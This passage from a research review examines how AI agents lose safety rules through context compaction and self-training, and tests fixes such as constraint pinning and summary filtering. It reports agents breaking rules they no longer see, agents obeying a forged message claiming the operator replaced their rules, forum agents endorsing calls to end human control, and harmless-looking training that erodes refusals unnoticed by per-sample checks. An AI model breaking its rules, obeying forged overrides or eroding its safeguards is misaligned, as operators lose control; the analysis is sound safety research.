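Rules were also more likely to survive the later they appeared in the history. The set-up that kept 36% of rules from the beginning kept 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those near the end, so a rule that a user gives only once, at the start of a long session, is the most likely to be lost.

The effect also depends on how the rule reaches the agent, because many programs never compact certain parts of the input. With three models and the five company policies, Chen found these increases in violations after compaction:

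| Where the rule was | Increase in violations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| System message, which the software keeps | 0 |
| Instruction from the user | 50 |
| Entry in the agent's memory | 45 |
| Result of a tool call | 33 |

These categories work differently in different products. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* explains that Claude Code's compaction condenses the conversation into one summary, then reloads the system prompt, memory and a file of project instructions. A rule in the project file is therefore reloaded, but a rule given only in a chat message remains only if the summary includes it.

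Chen also separated the model that wrote the summary from the one that acted on it. The table shows how often agents broke company policies in each combination, with 15 sessions per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked robust when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the policy in about half of the sessions when another model had written the summary. The summariser matters more than the agent, but the agent clearly matters too, contrary to Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. When both agents worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the policy almost three times as often as Claude.

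Explicitly asking for constraints in the summary helps, but not reliably. When Wang and colleagues used a prompt that gives constraints their own section, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of rules in histories of web research but only 7% in ordinary chats. For two other models, adding a sentence that told them to preserve every lasting constraint raised the share kept in chats from 1% to 25% in one and from 3% to 38% in the other.

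### Frontier agents over many compactions

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked what happened to rules during long runs by more capable agents. In one benchmark, an agent can run a program but can't see its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The task prompt contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

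On average, 0.92 out of three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to include constraints that should persist. A judge model counted the missing rules. When it disagreed with a human annotator, it had usually marked a lost rule as kept, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

The number of missing rules varied widely between models. Over all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.51. The GPT models compacted much more often than Opus at the lowest limit, so the later averages probably come mostly from the models that lose the most rules. Some of the increase from 0.92 to 2.65 may therefore reflect a change in which models are being counted rather than a loss within each run.

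Chen's experiment gives separate evidence that losses compound. Violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. They found 269 constraints that still applied when the software compacted the history, and checked whether the next summary contained them. 81% survived. The summaries lost 6% of feature requests, such as a button to add, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on scope, such as a file the agent should leave alone.

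A survival rate of 81% seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that summaries kept only 17% of rules on average. Differences between the tests could explain most of the gap. Wang and colleagues mainly used smaller models, and the rules they inserted often had nothing to do with the surrounding conversation, such as writing all numbers as words, whereas the constraints in the coding sessions concerned the work in progress. But when they tested 126 naturally occurring constraints from software projects, none of their set-ups kept more than 29%, so smaller models seem to lose relevant constraints too.

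These losses may not show up in task scores. When Salle and colleagues varied the compaction limit between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest limit and twice at the highest. The researchers suggest that agents recover the goal and their progress by re-reading their own files. An instruction not to use the internet isn't recorded in those files, so agents can't recover it this way.

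Compaction does lower scores on some tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest limit. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compacted the histories of successful runs, after which twelve frontier models completed an average of 56.7% of tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5, completed 68.5%. Scores can therefore stay stable after compaction but don't always, and a stable score doesn't show that the agent still has its rules.

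### Does behaviour fall back to the model's default?

In the theory of learning chains, the original data fade and the learners' prior remains. If agents work in a similar way, an agent that has lost a rule should break it as often as one that never received it. Let q be the share of summaries that drop the rule, and v₀ the violation rate when nobody gives the rule. If agents also obey every rule they can still see, the violation rate after compaction is

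v = q × v₀

Since q can't be more than 1, the violation rate after compaction should never be higher than the rate with no rule at all. Chen measured both rates, with 27 sessions per model in each condition.

| Model | No rule given | Rule given, then compacted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6 | 48% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
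| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

The overall result roughly fits the prediction. In sessions where the summary dropped the rule, agents broke it 38% of the time, not far below the 47% for agents that never had a rule. GLM and Gemini did much better than their defaults because their summaries usually kept the rule.

DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule, which the formula does not allow. Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden task look like normal pending work while leaving out the reason not to do it. But the differences are six sessions out of 27 for DeepSeek and three for Kimi, so they could be due to chance.

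Chen's explanation is plausible because other experiments show that summaries also add instructions. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. They then traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 runs, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary, and in 15 of those, the entry had changed the meaning of the user's request. For example, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed the next step as sending the film list, and the agent sent every title it had found.

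*Slipstream* describes a similar error in a coding task. The user wanted to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another, but the summary contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere. An agent with no summary would not have had that instruction. A bad summary can therefore make an agent do something it would not do by default, so the default is only part of the explanation.

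Wang and colleagues tested the fallback more directly. They gave gpt-oss-120b tools such as email, long agent histories and six rules, and measured how often it complied.

| What the model had in its input | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history, rule never given | 27.8% |
| Full history, rule at the start | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule added at the end | 99.7% |

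To express how much of a rule's effect remains, they divide the gain in compliance after compaction by the gain when the rule is certain to be present:

(31.8 − 27.8)/(99.7 − 27.8) ≈ 6%

So the model behaved almost as if it had never received the rule. In a larger multiple-choice test with open-weight summarisers, compliance after compaction was 51% to 61%, compared with 46% to 51% when the rule had never appeared. Each question had only two possible answers, so a rate near 50% could also mean the model was guessing, which makes the experiment with tools better evidence of default behaviour.

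It also shows that avoiding compaction would not solve the problem. The model still failed to comply about a quarter of the time when it had the full history of about 100,000 tokens, with the rule at the start. Chen's agents never broke a visible rule, but their histories were much shorter.

Falling back to the default isn't always dangerous. One of the six rules told the agent not to ask for confirmation before making changes, and an agent that forgets this rule becomes more cautious. Compliance with the 126 constraints from software projects was 80% to 86% after compaction, even though the summaries had lost most of them. The model may have followed many of these constraints by default, or worked them out from what the agent had already done.

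### How often agents break the rules they lose

A lost rule leads to a violation only if the rule becomes relevant again and the model then breaks it. Chen ended each session with a forbidden request so that every rule became relevant. In ordinary work, lost rules may rarely become relevant again.

Salle and colleagues found that the timing of violations in their program-writing runs depended on the model. Of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, 10 contained a violation before any compaction, so lost rules can't explain how the cheating started. By contrast, only 1 of the GPT models' 21 rule-breaking runs contained a violation before the first compaction, and in 15 the first violation came after a summary that had dropped the relevant rule.

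That pattern is weaker evidence against compaction than it looks, because the GPT models' summaries dropped most rules at nearly every compaction. Most violations would have followed such a summary even if dropping rules had no effect. The researchers therefore compared dropped and kept rules directly, excluding runs that had broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

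The real coding sessions gave a similar result. Half of the dropped constraints never came up again. Of those that did, agents violated 7 of 24 (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) for constraints kept in the summary. This difference could also be due to chance. The gap was wider for instructions about how to work, where agents violated 4 of 7 dropped constraints and 3 of 19 kept ones, but these numbers are very small.

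Scores that count rule-breaking runs as zero fell as the number of compactions rose, while ordinary scores stayed flat. But runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more time to break a rule, so this result doesn't show whether compaction or run length caused the drop.

The controlled experiments show that removing a rule from a summary can change what an agent does. Chen changed only the rule, and violations went from 60% to 0%. Salle and colleagues' observations suggest that the effect is smaller and harder to detect in everyday use. In the coding sessions, agents violated more constraints that were still in the summary (26) than constraints that had disappeared from it (7), because the summaries kept most constraints.

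## What changes when the model is also retrained on its own output?

An agent that loses a rule in a summary still has its safety training, because compaction does not touch the model's weights. That is no longer true when a developer trains the model on its own output. The state is then the weights themselves, and each round has two steps:

w(t) → data(t+1) → w(t+1)

The model with weights w(t) generates data, and a training program uses the data to produce new weights w(t+1). The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of w(t), so retraining can change it too. A change in the weights can affect later answers on any subject, so the damage can spread further than in a rewriting loop, where the developer can throw away a leaflet that has drifted and start again with the same model.

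Developers often train models on their own output deliberately, because doing so can improve reasoning and instruction-following. They can also do it by accident, since they collect training text from the web, and language models write a growing share of that text.

### Model collapse

Early research on these loops focused on quality rather than safety. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models degrade as each generation learns from the output of the one before. The models lose rare kinds of content, and their output becomes less varied.

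Rare topics can disappear partly because of sampling. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's texts is about a certain rare disease, and the next model learns from 1,000 of these texts. The chance that none of them is about the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no example to learn from and may never write about the disease.

Later work found that real data can prevent much of this. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when developers train only on synthetic data, but that they can limit it by accumulating real data over the rounds or keeping its share high enough.

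Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, worked out how much the share matters. If a fraction α of each round's training data is fresh and real, an error from m rounds ago contributes to the current divergence from the real data in proportion to

(1 − α)^(2m)

If every round adds an error of the same size, the total error levels off at 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times that size, where α is the share of real data. This is 5.3 times with 10% real data and 1.3 times with 50%. The total levels off because each round shrinks the old errors, as with repeated image edits. The formula leaves out constant factors and applies when training errors are small in nearly all rounds. In a 20-round test on artificial data, the model's output gradually dispersed with 10% real data, kept its structure with 50%, and remained stable with 90%.

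*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a less encouraging result, a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

However, real data only help a model retain what the data contain. Fresh encyclopaedia articles could maintain a model's knowledge of rare diseases, but they include no examples of refusing a dangerous request. Research on model collapse therefore provides little evidence about whether refusals last.

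### Losing refusals by training on safe answers

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied refusals directly in October 2026, using a method called recursive self-distillation. Distillation usually means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model is both. The teacher sees the prompt plus some extra text, the cue, such as a helpful hint, while the student sees only the prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's, so the model learns to behave without the cue as it would with it. In the recursive version, the updated model becomes the teacher for the next update.

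The gap that training reduces is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) × ln(P(z)/Q(z))

It is zero when P and Q are the same, and large when Q gives little probability to outcomes that are common under P.

The researchers used 20 harmful prompts that the models initially refused or otherwise answered safely. Two cues, "Excellent" and "I like Owls", do not ask the model to comply, and adding them to a prompt did not make the untrained models more compliant. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", served as a control.

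In the off-policy version of the method, the teacher writes the answers used for training. With "Excellent" as the cue, this version raised compliance on a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, none of which had appeared in training, from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B. The owl cue had a similar effect, raising Phi-4's compliance to 89%. The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same.

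In the on-policy version, the student writes the answers, and the teacher only supplies the target probabilities. The effect was milder but still large. Compliance reached 47% to 57% with "Excellent", and 73% for Qwen3 with the owl cue.

These figures are close to peaks because the researchers chose the point in training at which the models showed the most harmful behaviour on a separate set of questions. With more training, the models eventually produced nonsense, such as repeating the cue. With "Excellent" or the owl cue, the off-policy models peaked early, after three to six passes through the 20 prompts (60 to 120 updates).

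### Why the repetition matters

Two further controls show that the rise in compliance depended on the recursion. Compliance fell slightly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the first teacher's safe answers, and it did not rise when they kept the original model as the teacher throughout.

The researchers suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, and that these shifts accumulate with each round of retraining. Suppose a model opens 99% of its answers to harmful requests with a standard refusal, and the cue multiplies the odds of any other opening by 1.1. A student that matches a frozen teacher uses another opening 1.1% of the time, however long training continues. If the student becomes the next teacher, the cue multiplies the odds by 1.1 again. After 50 rounds, the odds have grown 117-fold, and 54% of answers open differently. A different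 opening can still lead to a refusal, which may be why the cue did no harm at first.

Measurements partly fit this account. The trained models differed from the original mainly in the first few tokens of their answers. Qi and colleagues argue in *Safety alignment should be made more than just a few tokens deep* (2025) that safety training also changes those tokens most. The account does not explain why "Excellent" and a remark about owls push those tokens in a harmful direction, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave that question open.

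The effect also appeared with more natural feedback. Another model played a friendly user who praised refusals and never asked for compliance, and Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64%. In the on-policy version, though, the simulated user was instructed to respond positively to whatever it read, so it would have praised unsafe answers too once the model began to give them.

Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, compliance rose more in larger models, with an increase of 64 percentage points in the largest. Scores on school mathematics and on following formatting instructions did not fall, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed the change.

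### Harmless prompts and harmless data

All the experiments so far used harmful prompts, which a developer could remove from the training data. The researchers report that random harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in early trials. But when they used a selection procedure to find particular harmless prompts, training on those alone raised compliance in both models:

| Training on selected harmless prompts | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 14B |
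|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 31% |
| On-policy | 70% | 53% |
| Off-policy | 70% | 83% |

The increases were much smaller on a second benchmark, which scores how harmful an answer is. Phi-4 rose from 4% to about 20%, and Qwen3's on-policy increase was not statistically significant.

Checking each training sample would not have caught this, because each one consisted of a harmless question, a harmless cue and, as far as the paper reports, a harmless answer. The harm comes from how the update changes the weights, which depends on the model as well as the text. The proof that a per-step check keeps a run safe requires the check to cover the full state, which here is the weights, but a check on training samples covers only text. A developer could detect the change by testing the updated model on harmful requests.

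An accident would be unlikely if it required specially selected prompts, but the evidence that it does is mixed. When the researchers trained the models on the 20 harmless prompts that their method rated least risky, Qwen3's compliance fell to between 23% and 28%, as they had hoped, but Phi-4's rose from 26% to about 50%. Harmless prompts may therefore not need special selection to raise Phi-4's compliance, though the paper gives no figures for random ones.

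Evidence from a different kind of training suggests that harmless data can weaken safety even when it isn't specially selected. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined Absolute-Zero, a system in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. The study measured how often four models responded safely to harmful requests before and after this training.

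| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Refusals of requests for harmful code fell much further, from 31% to 1% in the smaller coding model and from 33% to 5% in the larger one. Shao and colleagues inspected the self-generated data for one model and found only ordinary coding tasks.

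Recursion may not be the main cause in this case. When the researchers used the correctly solved problems for plain fine-tuning, the smaller coding model's share of safe responses fell to 52%, lower than after the original training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw no such harm from plain fine-tuning, but their data consisted of safe answers to harmful requests, which reinforced the constraint in a way that coding solutions do not. A model might therefore refuse less often because small shifts accumulate, or because nothing in the new data reinforces refusal.

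### Traits that fade or stay the same

Training a model on its own output does not always amplify small tendencies. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that other traits usually don't grow. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, like pressing a lift button that is already lit.

The researchers planted one of seven traits in a model by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples. The traits included sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, a superstitious belief in luck, and a mystical "bliss" style. The model then answered open-ended questions, many of them about personal dilemmas, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the answers. That copy produced the training data for the next fresh copy, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers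 counted a run as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

In most runs the trait persisted or faded. In a parallel experiment, where models wrote and learned from free-form documents instead of chat answers, the trait was amplified in 12 of 270 runs (4%). Small changes could eliminate amplification in the chat experiments. The belief in luck grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples, but with 26 it dropped almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The researchers also repeated a run in which the belief had grown ten times, varying only the random choices, and none of the repeats reproduced the growth. For sycophancy, five of ten repeats reproduced it.

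Amplified models also tended to become incoherent. One that had learned to express a belief in luck ended up answering mostly with lucky emoji. A developer would notice this long before release, unlike the loss of refusals in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment, where the models still wrote fluently.

How long bliss lasted depended on the amount of data in each cycle. It stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and with enough data it lasted for at least 20 cycles. Similarly, in the chain of label writers, reading more labels slowed the return to the shared prior. Here the initial model corresponds to the prior, because every cycle starts from it again.

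Preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) was the exception. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The researchers took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, and continued training from the latest weights. Traits then grew over a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. The answers remained fairly coherent, although sentences became shorter. When each cycle started again from the initial weights, the growth mostly disappeared.

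Roe and colleagues designed this experiment to imitate a company that keeps updating a model on its users' preferences. If users like being agreed with, each update could make the model a little more sycophantic.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The set-ups differ in ways that could explain most of the disagreement:

| | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Roe and colleagues, imitation | Roe and colleagues, preferences |
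|---|---|---|---|
| Each round starts from | Latest weights | Initial weights | Latest weights |
| The model learns to match | Its own behaviour with a cue | The previous model's answers | Its latest answers, not the initial model's |
| What the researchers measured | Compliance with harmful requests | Strength of a planted trait | Strength of a planted trait |
| Usual result | Large increase | Trait persists or fades | Trait grows |

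Both loops that amplified a trait carried the weights forward and repeatedly pushed them in one direction, away from the model's existing behaviour. Plain imitation has no such push, because a perfect copy would behave exactly like the previous model, and copying errors are as likely to weaken a trait as to strengthen it unless something else favours one direction. Carrying the weights forward is not enough by itself, since the frozen-teacher control also carried them forward and caused no harm.

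The two papers also define failure differently. Roe and colleagues looked for unwanted traits that grow. In their experiments traits often faded, which is a failure when the trait is a safety constraint. They did not measure refusals, and in the imitation experiments on chat models each cycle began with the original safety training intact. Their results therefore give good reason to doubt that harmful traits usually grow from cycle to cycle, but much weaker evidence that refusals last when each cycle starts from the previous cycle's weights.

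Neither set-up is close to how a leading company trains its models. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 20 prompts at a time and models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Must safety vanish in a closed system?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a much broader claim in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, that a group of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, remain isolated from people, and stay safe at the same time. Moltbook is an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

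Their argument begins with information. Let V stand for human values and W(t) for the agents' weights after t rounds. The mutual information I(V; W) measures how much the weights reveal about human values. In an isolated system, the next weights depend only on the present ones, so W(t+1) can't reveal anything about V that W(t) did not. There are two ways to write what both sets of weights reveal together:

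I(V; W(t)) + 0 = I(V; W(t+1)) + I(V; W(t) | W(t+1))

The zero is what W(t+1) adds once W(t) is known. The last term, which is what W(t) adds once W(t+1) is known, cannot be negative, so

I(V; W(t+1)) ≤ I(V; W(t))

This is the data-processing inequality, and it is correct, but it allows the information to stay the same, as it does if the weights never change. It is also trivial unless V is uncertain, because the mutual information with a fixed quantity is always zero. To apply it, we have to treat V as one of several possible sets of human values and ask how well the weights indicate which one is real.

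More importantly, a model that carries less information about human values does not necessarily produce more unsafe output. Suppose people object to either type A or type B requests, with equal probability, and developers train a model to refuse whichever type people object to. Its weights then carry one bit of information about human values. If the model drifts until it refuses everything, its weights are the same in both cases and carry no information, yet it never gives an unsafe answer. A model that refuses only the requests people find acceptable still carries the full bit, but it gives an unsafe answer to every request they object to. The induction proof for filtered loops gives another counterexample, because an isolated system with a perfect, unchanging check never releases an unsafe output, whatever happens to its weights.

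Wang and colleagues therefore need a second step, about coverage. Suppose the agents train on N samples per round, and some kind of safe output makes up a share P of what they produce. The chance that this kind is missing from the training data is

(1 − P)^N ≤ e^(−NP)

When P is about 1/N, this is again about 37%, as in the example of the rare disease. So far this is ordinary sampling. The paper then assumes that if neither this kind of output nor anything similar is in the data, its expected share after the update is at most

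(1 − η) × P + r

where η is a fixed rate of loss between 0 and 1, and r is a remainder whose size the assumption leaves open. This assumption carries the result, because it turns absence from the data into decline. The paper does not prove it. In the fine-tuning control by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training on 20 safe answers slightly lowered compliance across hundreds of other requests, so an update can strengthen refusals that are not in the data. The assumption can be true only if "similar" is broad enough to include such cases.

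Even with the assumption, the theorem shows only that the agents' outputs move away from an ideal distribution, as measured by KL divergence. It does not show that unsafe outputs increase. According to the paper, probability can shift to unsafe outputs or concentrate on a few safe ones. In the second case, the outputs become less varied but no less safe. The next table gives an invented example.

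| | Ideal | Early round | Late round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | 50% | 45% | 1% |
| Refusals | 50% | 45% | 99% |
| Unsafe answers | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the ideal | 0 | 0.11 | 1.61 |

The divergence rises fifteenfold while unsafe answers disappear. The late system fails by becoming nearly useless, but most readers would take the claim that safety vanishes to mean that unsafe answers increase. The formal result is also weaker than the paper's subtitle, which describes safety as "always vanishing". Under the corollary, isolated systems only "typically" degrade, and only once parts of the safe set have already become rare.

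### The experiments and the forum

Wang and colleagues also tested two small closed systems based on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In the first, one agent wrote questions and another learned to solve them, with reinforcement learning updating both. In the second, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory.

The safety test used 50 harmful requests with a known attack on the model's safeguards. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale, and the attack succeeded more often. In the memory system, resistance to the attack declined more slowly, but accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell more steeply.

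Both systems got worse, as the paper predicts, but the experiments only weakly support the theorem. The responses were already harmful at the start, and the models were tested under attack rather than in ordinary use. The paper doesn't compare them with a system that received outside data for the same number of rounds, so isolation may not be the cause. Training on ordinary coding solutions also reduced safety in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The theorem describes agents that learn by imitating sampled outputs, but one of these systems used reinforcement learning and the other relied on a memory.

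The rest of the evidence consists of episodes from Moltbook. Some agents founded a mock religion called Crustafarianism, and others said they had joined. Some replied approvingly to posts calling for the end of human control. One agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same generic compliment about software architecture. Wang and colleagues present the forum as a closed system in which agents fail to correct one another.

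Moltbook was not closed to human input. According to Fortune (2026), the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents, and one of its researchers said there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or a person. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell the two apart by timing, since agents left to themselves post at regular intervals. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15% posted regularly and 55% posted so irregularly that a person was probably prompting them. Li also traced six viral phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

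Timing is indirect evidence, because an agent might post irregularly for technical reasons. A 44-hour shutdown gave it some support. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward, and the irregular accounts returned first, as we would expect if people were actively using them.

The episodes also differ from the process in the theorem. Wang and colleagues do not report that anyone retrained the agents' models on forum posts, so the weights presumably stayed fixed. They attribute some of the failures to long interactions that gradually weaken safeguards, but Li found that 94% of comments were direct replies to a post and received no replies themselves.

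*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that they corrected one another by objecting to posts that broke community norms. It also found that agents moved further from their stated personas the more they interacted, and that hostile early posts led to more conflict in the replies. Some drift therefore did occur on the forum, though people may have written some of the text in this dataset too.

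## What keeps a constraint in force over many steps?

Most methods for limiting drift rely on an anchor, an input that has not passed through the loop. For example, software can put a rule back into an agent's context after every summary, or tie each edit of a photograph to the original. This gives later steps a source that earlier steps can't have altered.

### Learners who also see the world

In the convergence theorem, learners drift to their prior because each one learns only from its predecessor. In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) gave learners data from the world as well, but this did not always lead them to the truth. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) explains that the outcome depended on what the learners passed on. If they passed on examples that looked just like real data, the last learners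 did no better than someone who had seen only one learner's share of the real data. If they passed on their full posterior, the chain converged on the truth, however little data each learner saw, because the posterior included the evidence from all earlier learners.

The label writers from the earlier example show why. Suppose each newcomer reads 20 labels by the previous writer and ten fresh labels by the first writer, who prints warnings on 90% of them. If newcomers treat all 30 labels alike, the expected habit settles at

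(1 + 0.9 × 10)/(10 + 10) = 50%

The expected habit settles at 50% with the anchor and 10% without it. A newcomer would also infer 50% from the ten anchor labels alone, so the previous writer's labels make no difference in the long run. If each writer instead passes on a full posterior and the next one updates it with ten fresh labels, the expected habit reaches 83% after ten writers and 88% after fifty.

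A weak anchor can therefore leave a loop partway between the original and the default. A written rule is a stronger anchor than ten labels because it leaves the model much less to infer.

People usually pass on something between raw examples and a full posterior. Whalen and colleagues asked 927 participants in 45 chains to work out which of eight blocks were "blickets". Each person saw a slightly unreliable machine test some of the blocks and received the previous participant's answers for all eight. Accuracy improved along the chains, but the improvement was limited in most conditions. Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, disputes the claim that knowledge can't accumulate through observation alone, and suspects that the 2009 experiments were too weak to detect slow progress.

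### Losing less at each step

A chain can also preserve its starting point without an anchor, if each step loses little enough. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved this for a finite set of languages. The chance that a learner adopts the wrong language falls exponentially with the number of examples it hears, so the lessons need to grow only slowly. It is enough for learner t to hear

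m(t) = (4/d²) × (ln(t/ε) + C)

examples. Here d measures how much the original language differs from the most similar alternative, and C is a constant. Every learner then has at least a 1 − ε chance of adopting the original language, however long the chain. The bound on the loss at step t shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. The hundredth learner needs more examples than the tenth, and the thousandth needs only the same number more again.

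An agent's context window is limited, so its summaries have to leave out details, which can include parts of a safety rule. Copying the rule word for word at every step keeps it intact.

### Returning to a safe state

The simplest anchor is a safe starting text to which the software sometimes returns. In the earlier two-state loop, a safe text becomes unsafe with probability a = 0.01 and an unsafe text becomes safe with probability b = 0.04, so 20% of texts are unsafe in the long run. Suppose the software also goes back to the original safe text with probability r after each step. The long-run unsafe share u must then satisfy

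u = (1 − r) × [(1 − u)a + u(1 − b)]

which gives

u = (1 − r)a / [r + (1 − r)(a + b)]

With r = 0.1, this is 0.009/0.145, or 6.2%. The last column of the table covers a loop in which unsafe texts never become safe by themselves (b = 0).

| Chance of a restart after each step | Unsafe share, b = 0.04 | Unsafe share, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 1% | 16.6% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
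| 50% | 0.95% | 0.99% |

Restarts help most when the loop can't recover without them. With a restart probability of r = 0.1 per step, the current text is on average nine steps from the anchor, so the loop rarely gets far into the late stages, where most of the damage occurs. The influence of the starting state also shrinks by at least 10% per step, whatever the model does, and falls below 1% after 44 steps.

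However, restarts don't stop a safe text from becoming unsafe, so they come too late if each step sends an email. They also discard good changes along with bad ones, so a loop that polishes a draft would lose all its work about once every ten steps.

### Putting rules back after compaction

A gentler method, which Chen tested as "constraint pinning", keeps the agent's progress and restores only the rules. The software protects constraints held in the context by storing them where compaction can't alter them, adding them back word for word after each compaction, and checking that they are still in force there.

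None of the seven models broke a pinned rule, whereas compaction without pinning led to violations in 30% of sessions. A larger test on five models also found no violations of pinned rules in 270 sessions, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 1.4%. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. Chen also gave three models requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the spending limit. They completed 99% of these when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in the full history. Software that always kept the oldest message also prevented violations, but this works only for rules in that message.

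Even with pinning, agents broke the rules in 17% of sessions when a later message claimed that the operator had replaced them. Adding a statement that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced this to 10%. The text alone doesn't show whether such a message is genuine, so Chen concludes that real rule changes need a channel outside the conversation. Pinning also requires a rule that the software can quote, so a preference that a user shows only by correcting the agent's work is hard to pin.

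Nor does a restored rule guarantee compliance. In Wang and colleagues' email experiment, the agent sometimes deleted messages even after a reminder to wait.

### Checking summaries against the history

A summary can also add instructions that nobody gave, and pinning doesn't remove these. Min and Chen developed a filter that splits each summary into entries and retrieves the relevant results of earlier tool calls. A separate judge model then scores whether each entry contains information from those results or from the previous summary, and the filter deletes entries that score below 0.5.

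In one task, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out. The agent deleted the meditation line instead of changing the answer to "no", and failed in two of three runs. When the filter was used, it removed the unsupported entry, and the agent relied on the original request and succeeded in all three runs.

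Across two benchmarks and two agent models, the filter raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The judge cost $1.19 to $1.52 per 1,000 tasks, and the agents used slightly fewer tokens because their summaries were shorter. The filter has to run at every compaction because the summarising model kept inventing new entries. Using the summarising model as its own judge gave worse results than using no filter in three of the four settings.

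These tests measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they obeyed safety rules. The filter also protects the context only against additions, so it can't restore a missing rule. It can also delete a valid one. In one task, it removed a note that limited a text message to newly registered recipients. One model worked out the restriction again from the user's request, but the other failed in two of three runs.

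The user's request stayed visible throughout these tasks. In a long conversation, compaction may remove the user's earlier messages. A filter that doesn't treat those messages as a source could delete the only record of a rule. Pinning the rules and filtering the rest of the summary would address both problems, but nobody appears to have tested the combination.

### Keeping images close to the original

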